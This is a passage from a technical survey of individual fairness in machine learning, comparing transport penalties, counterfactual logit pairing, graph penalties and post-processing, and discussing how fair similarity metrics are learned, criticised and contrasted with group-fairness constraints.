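Using the labels has one advantage. A constant score, which the transport penalty accepts, usually has a high loss and so can't pass a test based on worst-case loss. Yurochkin and colleagues present this as part of their definition, which asks for accuracy as well as similar treatment. For absolute error, a low worst-case loss even guarantees a low transport penalty. The distance between $h(X)$ and $h(X')$ is at most the sum of their distances from the label, and each of those averages at most $L_{\text{adv}}$, so

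$$R(h) \le 2\,L_{\text{adv}}(h).$$

This guarantee is useful only when a classifier can predict the labels well. Suppose every borrower repays with probability 0.7, and the bank gives all of them a score of 0.7. The average absolute error is 0.42 because repayment is random. The bound then allows a transport penalty of up to 0.84, although the actual penalty is zero. Vargo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by auditing the gap between worst-case and ordinary loss. This gap is zero for the constant score, but it is also zero for the physician.

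### Pairs from a list

A developer who already knows which changes should not matter can skip the search. Garg, Perot and colleagues did this for classifiers that detect toxic comments. Their starting point was a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), they proposed counterfactual logit pairing, which minimises

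$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(y, h(x)\big) + \beta \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)}\,\big|g(x) - g(x')\big|.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the logit, $\Phi(x)$ is the set of versions of the comment with other identity words, and $\beta$ is a weight. At each training step, the method draws one random version of each comment by replacing every listed identity word with another. The logits of the two sentences above differ by about 7.8. Because the penalty uses logits, it also counts differences between confident predictions such as 0.98 and 0.999, whose logits are three units apart.

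Garg and colleagues compared this with two even simpler methods. Counterfactual augmentation adds the altered comments to the training data under their original labels, so it is worst-case loss training with the altered comments drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. Blindness replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. This guarantees equal outputs for single-word swaps, but not for pairs such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", and the model can still infer the group from the rest of the comment.

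Logit pairing needs no fair metric, no budget and no labels in its second term. When the list covers the bias, it can work as well as the transport penalty. If the developer swaps every applicant's name, the average change in score is $b$. With squared error, the best bonus is then $0.2 - \beta$, the same formula as for the transport penalty at a budget of 0.1.

The pairing penalty can miss bias that affects scores through another feature. Suppose the applicants' data also includes a neighbourhood $z$, equal to 0 or 1, which matches the name group for 90 per cent of people. If the weight on qualifications stays at 0.05 and the pairing penalty is heavy enough to remove the name bonus, the best remaining fit to the biased labels gives people from neighbourhood 1 a bonus of 0.16. Swapping names no longer changes the score, so the penalty is zero, but group A applicants still score 0.128 higher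 on average than equally qualified group B applicants. The transport penalty detects this only if the fair metric puts the two neighbourhoods close together. Someone still has to decide that neighbourhood is irrelevant to the job, but they don't then have to list every combination of changes.

Averaging over random swaps also makes rare problems look small. Garg and colleagues trained with 35 identity words, so each word has 34 possible replacements. If only one replacement changes a comment's logit, by 3.4, the average change for that comment is 0.1. An adversary who may swap words freely would always choose that replacement.

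Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, added that many identity words indicate a group only in certain contexts, so a mechanical swap can turn "white house" into "black house". Some swaps also change the correct label. "That's so gay" uses the identity word as an insult, but "That's so straight" doesn't, so a good toxicity classifier should treat them differently. Garg and colleagues expected fewer such cases among non-toxic comments, so they applied the penalty only to comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. Their method therefore uses labels again, but only to decide which comments the penalty covers.

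Dorner and colleagues tried to improve the pairs themselves. They generated alternative sentences with longer word lists, with a model trained to rewrite mentions of one group as mentions of another, and with GPT-3. Crowdworkers judged that the two sentences deserved the same treatment in more than three quarters of the pairs. Because these judgements are expensive, Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict them for the remaining pairs, then applied logit pairing to the pairs that passed. They chose logit pairing because the transport methods need a metric of a particular mathematical form. Such a metric may not exist for a given task, even though people can often say whether two sentences deserve the same treatment.

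### Pairs of prompts for language models

Recent methods adapt logit pairing to language models, which output text instead of a score. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts from four public collections. The prompts in each pair differ only in the race (black or white) or gender (female or male) they mention. An automated procedure, following a policy that domain experts helped write, labelled a pair invariant if both prompts should get the same response, dependent if a correct response needs the demographic information, and agnostic if either approach is acceptable. The fairness objectives apply only to invariant pairs, which addresses the "That's so gay" problem more directly than Garg and colleagues' rule did.

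Of the methods Demir and colleagues compare, Response Matching is the most similar to logit pairing. At each position in a response, the model produces a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word). Response Matching computes this distribution under both prompts, given the same response so far, and penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between the two distributions that is zero when they are equal. Demir and colleagues consider this too strict, because a good response to a woman may have to use "she" where the response to a man uses "he". It was also too weak in their tests, since the trained model still inserted short demographic phrases, after which the two responses diverged.

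Their preferred objectives compare rewards instead. Reinforcement learning already uses a reward model, which gives each response a number for its quality. With $m$ and $m'$ for the average rewards of the responses to the two prompts, one objective minimises $\tfrac12(m - m')^2$. The difficulty is that reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every reward under one prompt leaves all those comparisons unchanged but shifts $m - m'$ by 5. So Demir and colleagues rewrite the responses to the male prompt $x'$ to refer to a woman, score them under the female prompt $x$, and do the same in reverse:

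$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \text{swap}(y'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \text{swap}(y))]\Big)^2.$$

Any constant that the reward model adds for a prompt now cancels. But equal average rewards don't guarantee similar responses, just as equal losses don't guarantee similar outputs. Two people could get different advice with the same average reward, and the objective would be zero. The pairs also come from a fixed data set with two attributes, so training doesn't search for the wording that would change the response most.

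### Pairs found in the data

Records of real people offer another source of pairs. A developer can connect similar people in a graph, with weights

$$W_{ij} = \begin{cases} \exp\big(-\gamma\, d_X(x_i, x_j)^2\big) & \text{if } d_X(x_i, x_j) \le \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the neighbourhood threshold and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The graph Laplacian penalty adds up the squared differences in output along the connections:

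$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\big(h(x_i) - h(x_j)\big)^2 .$$

The name comes from the Laplacian matrix of the graph, $D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each person's total weight. This penalty is common in models of networks of users or products. It requires a similarity for every pair, which takes a lot of computation for large networks and even more effort if experts have to supply the similarities. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a few known similar pairs and alternates between training with the penalty on those pairs and predicting which other pairs are similar.

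Zhao and Ng compare each person with a weighted average of their neighbours instead of with every neighbour separately. Their penalty is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i} \Big(h(x_i) - \sum_j P_{ij}\,h(x_j)\Big)^2, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}}{\sum_k W_{ik}} .$$

The bracket is the person's residual. A large residual identifies a person whose score differs from those of similar people, while a pairwise penalty shows only that two people's scores differ. If one in ten people with a given qualification has a group B name and the classifier adds 0.2 to everyone else's score, then, with equal weights, the residuals are about −0.18 for group B and 0.02 for group A. The larger residuals therefore belong to the people the classifier treats badly.

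The averaging also hides score differences that cancel out. A person who scores 0.5 and has two equally close neighbours, with scores of 0.3 and 0.7, has a residual of zero. (Zhao and Ng's average includes the person's own score, which shrinks a residual but can't turn a non-zero one into zero.) Such cancellation can be systematic. Suppose eleven equally qualified applicants are arranged by age, each scores 0.05 less than the next younger one, and only adjacent applicants count as neighbours. The nine in the middle all have a residual of zero, because the younger neighbour's advantage cancels the older neighbour's disadvantage. Only the youngest and the oldest have non-zero residuals, although their scores differ by 0.5. The graph Laplacian counts all ten differences between neighbours. In general, the neighbourhood average detects jumps and bends in a score but is barely sensitive to a steady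 slope, however steep. Zhao and Ng prove that if every pair of neighbours satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant $c$, no residual exceeds $c\tau$, and they acknowledge that the converse fails because of cancellation.

Both penalties depend on the threshold. In the applicant example, changing only the name moves an applicant a distance of 0.1, so a threshold below 0.1 connects nobody across groups. Neither penalty then compares the two groups directly. A very large threshold connects people whose scores ought to differ. Zhao and Ng recommend reporting how many people have no neighbours, because their residual is zero by construction and they would otherwise appear to be treated perfectly fairly.

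Even a sensible threshold doesn't help when the data contain no similar applicants from the other group. At $\tau = 0.2$, applicants from different groups are neighbours if their qualifications differ by at most 0.1. Group B's qualifications stop at 6 and group A's start at 4, so 47.5 per cent of applicants have no neighbour in the other group, however large the data set. A classifier could give group A a bonus that starts at $q = 6.1$ and rises gradually to 0.19 at $q = 8$. Both graph penalties would reflect at most a somewhat steeper slope. But the first group B applicant with a qualification of 8 would score 0.19 less than an equally qualified group A applicant.

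### Invented people

The transport adversary finds this bonus at once, by giving a group A applicant with $q = 8$ a group B name. But it can also produce applicants unlike anyone who will ever apply. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) argues for realistic counterparts, because a classifier's response to inputs like those in its training data is better evidence of how it will behave in use. Its auditing method also uses optimal transport, but fixes both marginals. For example, it matches the women in the data with male counterparts at the smallest total distance, so that the counterparts together have the same distribution as the real men. The auditor then looks at the women whose decision differs from their counterpart's.

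Counterparts who are realistic in this sense may no longer be similar. If an auditor matches group B with group A in this way, every applicant gets a counterpart with two more points of qualification, because the groups differ by that much. The score without the bonus then changes by 0.1 for everybody, and the auditor has to work out whether the difference is justified. Black and colleagues accept this and treat their results as a starting point for investigation. During training, nobody sorts the justified differences from the others, so a penalty has more need of counterparts who are close under the fair metric.

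The budget prevents absurd counterparts only in directions that the metric counts as distance. If the data record gender as 0 or 1 and the metric ignores gender, gradient ascent may well end at a gender of 7, and training will then adjust the classifier to behave well on that meaningless input. A developer can reduce this problem by restricting the search to values that occur in the data. Text has no such simple restriction, because the adversary alters the numbers that represent a sentence.

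### Methods outside training

Some methods leave the training objective unchanged and instead transform the inputs into a fair representation, in which similar people are close together. An ordinary classifier then learns from the transformed data. If the transformation maps people at fair distance $d$ to points at most $K_1 d$ apart, and the classifier has Lipschitz constant $K_2$ on the transformed data, the whole system has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K_1K_2$. A classifier with a large $K_2$ can therefore still give similar people very different outputs, unless their representations are identical, in which case no classifier can distinguish them.

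Post-processing changes the outputs of a finished classifier. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, take the vector $\hat y$ of original outputs and solve

$$\min_f\; \|f - \hat y\|^2 + \beta\, f^\top (D - W) f, \qquad \text{with solution} \quad f = \big(I + \beta(D - W)\big)^{-1}\hat y .$$

The second term is the graph Laplacian penalty in matrix form. Two applicants with $q = 5$ and different names have biased scores of 0.45 and 0.25. With a connection of weight 1 and $\beta = 1$, the formula changes these to about 0.38 and 0.32, which reduces the difference to a third of its original size.

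This correction takes a single calculation, needs no access to the model's internals, and works with an annotator's yes-or-no judgements of similarity. It may be the only feasible option for a large system that its owner can't afford to retrain. But it only adjusts the scores for a list of people and leaves the classifier unchanged. For a new applicant, Petersen and colleagues keep earlier applicants' corrected scores fixed and average the new score with those of the applicant's neighbours. The result therefore depends on who applied before, and an applicant without neighbours gets no correction. Petersen and colleagues describe changing the training as arguably the most effective kind of intervention.

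For language models, *COFT* (2026) corrects the output during generation. At each step, it computes the next-token logits $z$ under the original prompt and $z'$ under a version with the sensitive attribute changed, then uses the blend $(1 - t)z + t z'$. If the user had sent the altered prompt, $z$ and $z'$ would swap, so for the same text so far the two blends differ by $(1 - 2t)(z - z')$, which is zero at $t = \tfrac12$. The method requires the model to process two prompts for every response and someone to supply the altered one.

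### The case for the penalty

The transport penalty combines advantages that each alternative has only in part. Like the pair and graph penalties, it needs no labels and has its own weight. Worst-case loss training has no such weight when changes to sensitive attributes add no distance. Like worst-case loss training, the transport penalty can test the classifier on people who are not in the data, which matters most where groups barely overlap, as with applicants whose qualification is above 6.

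The dual form makes the transport penalty practical to train. In a batch of 250 people drawn from the 36,177 training records of the income data, any particular neighbour of a given person has about a 0.7 per cent chance of appearing, so a graph penalty works only if the developer deliberately samples neighbours together. The transport penalty creates a counterpart for every person in every batch.

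All these advantages depend on having a fair metric. If a developer can list the few input changes that should not affect the output, and has checked that no other feature encodes the same information, logit pairing provides most of the benefit with a small fraction of the computation.

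## Where does the similarity metric come from, and what if it is wrong?

The usual fair metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which is a Euclidean distance with weights. Let $\varphi(x)$ be a list of numbers that describes person $x$. For tabular data these can be the raw features, and for text they usually come from a language model or a table of word meanings. The squared distance is

$$d_X(x, x')^2 = \big(\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\big)^\top\, \Sigma\, \big(\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\big),$$

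where $\Sigma$ is a square matrix that never makes the result negative. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared Euclidean distance.

Yurochkin and colleagues make the metric ignore sensitive differences by collecting the sensitive directions in a matrix $A$ and setting $\Sigma = I - P_A$, where $P_A$ projects onto the span of those directions. The distance then measures only the part of a difference that is perpendicular to the sensitive directions. With one sensitive direction $u$ of length 1 and a difference $v$ between two people, the distance is $\sqrt{\|v\|^2 - (u^\top v)^2}$, which is zero when $v$ is a multiple of $u$.

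### Finding the sensitive directions

If the data record the sensitive attribute for at least some people, the sensitive directions can be learned. Yurochkin and colleagues fit a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the other features, and use its weight vectors as the directions. Only this step needs the attribute, so a small subset of the data with the attribute recorded is enough. For the income data, they projected out the gender coordinate, the race coordinate and the weight vector of a logistic regression that predicts gender from all the other features. This weight vector can pick up features that encode gender, such as being recorded as a husband or a wife.

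But the classifier uses whatever predicts the group, including features that matter for the task. Suppose applicants have a qualification and a neighbourhood (0 or 1), and a classifier that predicts the name group gives them weights of 1 and 2. After projection, two applicants who differ only in neighbourhood are 0.45 apart, and two who differ only by a point of qualification are 0.89 apart. However, if an applicant from neighbourhood 1 has half a point more qualification than one from neighbourhood 0, their distance is zero, so a fair classifier must give them the same score. The original example has no neighbourhood, so qualification is the only feature besides the name that predicts the name group. Projecting out both the name and qualification puts everybody at distance zero, and only a constant score is fair.

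When nobody has recorded the attribute, the developer can use groups of inputs that people consider comparable, such as a list of first names. The method assumes that

$$\varphi_i = A u_i + B v_i + \text{noise},$$

where $u_i$ holds the sensitive attributes of input $i$ and $v_i$ the relevant ones. Within a comparable group, $v_i$ is nearly constant, so subtracting the group's average removes $Bv_i$ and leaves mostly the sensitive part. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which the remainder varies most, and the top $k$ of these become the sensitive directions. Pairs such as "king" and "queen" work in the same way, with the difference between the two words in place of the difference from an average.

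Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, call this method FACE and bound its error. Take the smallest variance along any sensitive direction and divide it by the largest variance that everything else contributes. The learned matrix differs from the correct one by at most

$$\frac{1}{\text{ratio} - 1}$$

plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number $n$ of pairs. At a ratio of 11 the fraction is 0.1. At a ratio of 2 it is 1, which guarantees nothing, because two projection matrices never differ by more than 1. More pairs don't reduce this fraction, but better-matched pairs do. (The bound is pessimistic. Noise of equal size in every direction increases it, although such noise does not turn the leading directions.)

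Their other method, EXPLORE, uses people's yes-or-no answers about whether two inputs are comparable. It assumes people say yes with probability $2/(1 + e^{d_X^2})$, which is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at a squared distance of 1 and 0.09 at 3. It then chooses the $\Sigma$ that makes the answers most likely. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can name large groups that differ only in sensitive ways, as with first names. They prefer EXPLORE when people disagree about what is comparable, because it can handle mixed pairs, though it learns less from a large clean group.

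### Asking people how similar others are

Both methods assume that the metric has the Mahalanobis form. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes no particular form. The method relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who can recognise similarity without defining it. The arbiter can easily answer questions such as "is $a$ closer to $b$ or to $c$?" but finds it hard to put a number on the distance between two people, so the method rarely requires one.

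The method chooses one person $r$ as a representative and sorts everyone else by distance from $r$, which takes only easy questions. It then asks the hard questions, which are the actual distances from $r$ to the nearest and farthest people in the list. If these distances differ by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, it splits the list in half and repeats this step on each half. Otherwise, it assigns everyone in that part of the list the same distance from $r$. For 1,000 people, distances between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 0.05$, this takes on the order of 10,000 easy questions and 20 hard ones, whereas the full metric has about 500,000 distances.

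The estimated distance between two people $x$ and $y$ is $|d_X(r, x) - d_X(r, y)|$. By the triangle inequality, this never exceeds the true distance, apart from the rounding error of $\alpha$. Ilvento's main observation is that underestimates are safe, because a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under smaller distances also satisfies it under the true ones. Underestimates also cannot lower the transport penalty, since the adversary keeps every plan it had under the true distances and may gain new ones.

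Underestimating distances reduces accuracy instead. Suppose the representative has $q = 5$, and all applicants are from one name group. Applicants with $q = 4$ and $q = 6$ are equally far from the representative, so the estimated distance between them is zero and they must get the same score. Adding a representative with $q = 2$ separates them, because it is 2 away from the first and 4 away from the second. Ilvento therefore takes the largest estimate over several representatives, and shows that choosing them at random works well if most people have many others close by.

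The basic method needs an arbiter who never changes their mind and whose answers are consistent with one another, or several arbiters who always agree. A relaxed version allows limited error in the arbiter's numerical answers and lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to decide.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only the easy questions and allow mistakes. They return to the Mahalanobis form, with a matrix of low rank. When a person judges whether $i$ is more like $j$ or $k$, they assume that

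$$\Pr[\text{answer } k] = \frac{e^{d_X(i,j)^2}}{e^{d_X(i,j)^2} + e^{d_X(i,k)^2}}.$$

If the two squared distances differ by 1, people choose the nearer person 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 3, people do so 95 per cent of the time. The algorithm looks for the matrix that makes the answers most likely. Gradient descent from an arbitrary start might fail, so the algorithm first uses a ranking method to estimate all pairwise distances and fits a rough matrix to them. From that start, after $T$ steps with $n$ people, the error is at most a constant times $e^{-T} + 1/n$.

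This guarantee requires answers to a fixed share of all possible questions, and the number of questions grows with the cube of $n$. For the 120 people in Olson and colleagues' artificial data, answering half of the questions would take about 840,000 answers, or almost 1,200 hours at five seconds each. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) notes that relative judgements may be easier for people to make but harder to obtain than absolute ratings, which organisations often already have from the past. It therefore tries to learn a metric from such ratings.

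Olson and colleagues simulated the answers instead of asking people. They drew a true metric at random and generated answers from their own model, on two artificial data sets and three real ones about employment, credit card default and diabetes. The estimates converged quickly to the true metric. They then trained classifiers with SenSeI under the learned metric and measured how much the loss grew, on average, when an adversary moved people to comparable inputs. The ratio of the new loss to the old was always between 0.996 and 1.007. The ratios under the learned and the true metric differed by at most 0.6 per cent. This is weak evidence that the learned metric is good enough, because a classifier that gives everyone the same score has a ratio of exactly 1 under any metric.

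In this model, the scale of the learned distances also depends on how consistent the answers are. If one panel makes fewer mistakes than another, the algorithm infers larger distances, even if both panels agree about who is similar. The input-space budget is measured on this scale, so if the developer keeps the same budget, the adversary can change the inputs less.

### What people say about defendants

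Two recent studies asked people questions of this kind about criminal defendants. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland court records to 234 people in the United States, all with a bachelor's degree. The two defendants in each pair had very similar criminal histories, but one was labeled low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants judged whether the difference in labels was fair. One group saw only the criminal histories, while a second group also saw the defendants' race, a third their sex and a fourth their age.

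| Information shown | Participants | Judgements of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 61 | 54.0% |
| With race | 57 | 55.9% |
| With sex | 56 | 54.2% |
| With age | 60 | 58.5% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but the optional comments were more informative. Of the 13 comments that mentioned race, 11 called the difference unfair and gave race no role in the judgement. Of the 66 that mentioned age, 62 per cent used it to justify the difference, often because younger people have more time left to commit crimes.

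Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the metric should include age and sex but ignore race. They base this mostly on legal and moral arguments, because the ratings don't separate the three features. The design also makes the ratings hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues planned to treat a rise in "fair" answers as a reason to leave a feature out of the metric. But if people accept different outcomes once they know the defendants' ages, they may regard age as a relevant difference, which is a reason to include it. The first row of the table shows a more serious problem for anyone who wants to learn a metric: over half of the judgements accepted opposite labels for people whom the researchers had selected as highly similar.

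Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, treated who is similar and how far their scores may differ as separate questions. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants. They saw profiles, with race omitted, drawn from data on COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.55 and 0.51 respectively. Shah fitted a separate Mahalanobis matrix for each population, using the majority answers.

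Thirty Black and thirty white respondents then each judged 200 pairs that the fitted metric counted as similar, saying whether the gap between the two risk scores was acceptable. The median tolerance, meaning the gap a respondent would accept half the time, was 0.039 in the Black panel and 0.063 in the white panel. Other summaries of the same 12,000 answers did not establish a difference between the panels. Agreement within each panel was only about 0.4.

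These tolerances are much stricter than a developer might guess. When Shah trained classifiers with a tolerance of 0.10 for both populations, 22 per cent of similar pairs had a larger gap than the panels' medians allowed. Training with the medians themselves reduced this to 3 per cent, while accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 per cent. (The training comparison used partly different features from those the annotators saw, so it does not show that the classifier meets their standard of similarity.)

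### What an error in the metric does

Yurochkin and colleagues worked out how a wrong metric affects worst-case loss training. They compare the worst-case loss on a sample of $n$ people under the learned metric with the worst-case loss on the whole population under the correct one. The gap is at most a sum of four terms. Three of them shrink as the sample grows, but the fourth does not:

$$\frac{L\,\delta_c\, D^2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

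Here $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs, $\delta_c D^2$ is the largest error in any squared distance, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with distance.

This term depends on the budget $\varepsilon$ through the dual variable $\lambda$. In the dual form, an error in the squared distance changes the adversary's objective for each person by at most $\lambda\delta_c D^2$. The optimal $\lambda$ is at most $L/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so a smaller budget allows a larger $\lambda$, which magnifies the error. Reducing the budget from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the term ten times as large.

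A similar bound for the transport penalty follows from the shape of its curve. Suppose every learned distance is within $\alpha$ of the correct one, and let $\hat R$ be the penalty under the learned metric. A plan that moves people by $\varepsilon$ on average under the correct metric moves them by at most $\varepsilon + \alpha$ under the learned one. Because the penalty per unit of budget never rises,

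$$R(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \hat R(\varepsilon + \alpha) \;\le\; \Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\Big)\hat R(\varepsilon).$$

An error in the metric can hide most of the unfairness if it is several times the budget, but it hardly matters if it is much smaller than the budget. Suppose the learned metric gives a change of name a distance of 0.3 instead of 0.1. At a budget of 0.05, the penalty on the biased applicant score falls from 0.1 to 0.033. At a budget of 1, it falls only from 0.245 to 0.235, but a budget that large also penalises the use of qualifications.

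In a projected metric, an error rotates the learned sensitive direction away from the true one. If the two are 5 degrees apart, a move of length 1 along the true direction has a distance of 0.087 instead of zero, so the adversary can no longer move freely along it. Moves along the learned direction have zero distance, but each unit changes relevant features by 0.087. Training then suppresses some useful information and leaves some of the bias in place.

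### An experiment with names

Yurochkin and colleagues tested two choices of sensitive directions on a classifier that labels words as positive or negative. The classifier's input for each word was 300 numbers from GloVe, a public table of word meanings. Ordinary training reached 95 per cent accuracy on words such as "smart" and "anxiety", but the classifier gave very different results for different people's names, which should have no sentiment.

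One version of the metric projected out the vectors of 94 names that an expert might list, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 of African-Americans. The other applied a singular value decomposition to the vectors of about 11,000 popular baby names from New York City and projected out the top 50 directions. Only 32 of the baby names were also on the expert list. Neither version used any information about race or gender in training.

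The race and gender gaps in the table are differences between groups of names in the average log-odds of a positive label. Yurochkin and colleagues also compared "Let's go get Italian food" with "Let's go get Mexican food" to check whether fairness extends beyond names.

| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Worst-case loss, plain Euclidean distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
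| Baby-name directions deleted from the inputs | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| Worst-case loss, baby-name directions | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Worst-case loss, expert list | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

The second row shows how much the result depends on the metric. Worst-case loss training removed 96 per cent of the race gap with the baby-name directions, but less than half with the plain Euclidean distance, which has no sensitive directions.

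The expert metric looks best on names, but Yurochkin and colleagues measured the race and gender gaps on the same 94 names that defined it. On the food sentences, a small test with only one pair, it left a gap of 1.11, which triples the odds of a positive label. The metric built from baby names left a gap of only 0.23, even though it ignored 50 directions and the expert metric ignored up to 94. The expert metric probably did worse because its directions also fit the peculiarities of individual names, which Yurochkin and colleagues call fairness over-fitting, while the decomposition of the baby names keeps what varies across thousands of names, including ethnic associations that other words share.

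### Fleisher's objections

More data and better algorithms can reduce these errors only if a correct metric exists and defines what is fair. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, doubts both conditions and argues that individual fairness should be one tool among several.

Treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. A system that advises a college to reject everybody meets that condition, yet capable applicants can complain that it is unfair. Defendants can make the same complaint if somebody raises every risk score by the same amount. The transport penalty misses both cases. Only the prediction loss counts against them, and it offers no protection if the labels themselves record years of excessive rejections. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that a fairness notion should rest on comparisons.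 On that view, a harm that everybody shares equally is a different kind of wrong. Fleisher considers a reply of this sort and answers that a definition that permits such harm is less useful for making machine learning ethical. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat a low penalty as sufficient for fairness.

Learned metrics can also inherit bias from the people who supply the judgements. Averaging over a large panel removes random mistakes but not a prejudice that most members share. If people unconsciously treat a change of name as a difference of 2 instead of 0.1, the biased applicant score has a penalty of only 0.005 at a budget of 0.05, and the bonus is almost undetectable. Ilvento assumes that the arbiter is free of explicit bias, but the arbiter may still have implicit bias. Shah's omission of race from the profiles helps, but other features may still suggest it. Fleisher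 proposes checking the results against group statistics, which can reveal bias in the metric. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, supports using individual and group fairness together, arguing that they do not fundamentally conflict. For tabular data, the developer can also publish the matrix $\Sigma$ so outsiders can see how much each feature counts.

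Choosing a metric requires the moral judgements that a definition of fairness ought to supply. Fleisher compares a university whose system favours white applicants, because racism makes their success more likely, with one that adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for unequal preparation. Each system can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under a suitable metric. We can decide which metric is right only if we have already judged when it is fair to use race.

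Dwork and colleagues largely accept this. They regard the metric in use as only society's current best approximation to the truth, so they want it to be public and open to revision. They also point out that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results, often without publishing them. On this view, the condition applies judgements that people have made openly about some cases consistently to all the others, rather than discovering what is fair. Fleisher finds this reply promising, although it gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness.

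Fleisher adds that Yurochkin and colleagues' method cannot allow affirmative action, because it requires the same result when only the sensitive attribute changes. This holds for the directions they chose, but a developer can choose others. In the applicant example, the developer can project out the direction that changes the name group from B to A and adds two points of qualification. A fair score must then compensate group B for those two points, as it did under the causal model in which group membership caused the difference. Dwork and colleagues had suggested such an adjustment for cases where unequal access to resources has left people's potential undeveloped.

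Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. Bridget and Claire have equal grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. An admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't decide. If indecision means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, Bridget's distance must equal both Claire's old distance and her new, smaller one, which is impossible.

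The weak point is inferring that two distances are equal because the committee is undecided. Ilvento's relaxed arbiter can call a comparison too close to decide, which only means that the two distances are within some margin of each other. With a margin of 0.05, all the committee's judgements fit distances from the ideal of 1.02 for Claire before the retake, 1.00 for Claire after it, and 1.01 for Bridget. This works for a gain of 20 points, but if the committee would still be undecided after a gain of 200, the margin must be so wide that the metric carries little information about anyone.

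*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) drops the metric and learns from people's feedback instead, which allows judgements of similarity that no metric could reproduce. Fleisher replies that this approach still assumes a numerical measure of similarity behind the feedback, so the same objection applies. It also applies to the transport penalty, because the adversary's budget has to limit some quantity. Logit pairing needs no metric, so it remains an option where such values decide most cases.

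## How does the penalty differ from a group-fairness constraint?

A group-fairness constraint needs no similarity metric, so it avoids the hardest problem of individual fairness. For demographic parity, the developer only has to know which group each person in the data belongs to. If the score is the probability of approval, the quantity to keep small is the parity gap,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid \text{group A}] - \mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid \text{group B}]\,\Big| .$$

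The transport penalty, with the difference between scores as output distance, is the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\,|h(X) - h(X')|\,\big]$$

that a transport plan can reach within the input-space budget.

The transport penalty takes the absolute value of each person's difference from their counterpart before averaging, so every difference counts in full. The parity gap averages over each group first and then takes the absolute value, so a favour to one member of a group can cancel an injustice to another.

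Computing the parity gap requires group labels for the training data, while the transport penalty needs none once the metric exists. Developers usually need some labels to find the sensitive directions for that metric, however. A group constraint also protects only the groups that the developer names. As Binns notes, a model can treat people equally by gender and by race when each is checked separately, yet still leave Black women worse off. A transport adversary finds such a combination if the metric assigns a small distance to changing both attributes.

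### Different criteria favour different scores

The applicant example shows how much the criteria differ. Suppose an applicant would repay a loan exactly when $q$ is at least 5, and the bank approves each applicant with probability equal to the score. Equalized odds then compares the groups' average scores separately among those who would repay and those who would default. In this example, the gap between the groups is the same size in both comparisons.

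| Score | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Transport penalty, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05q + 0.2s$ | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| $0.05q$ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| $0.05q + 0.05(1-s)$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 |
| $0.05q + 0.1(1-s)$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.100 |

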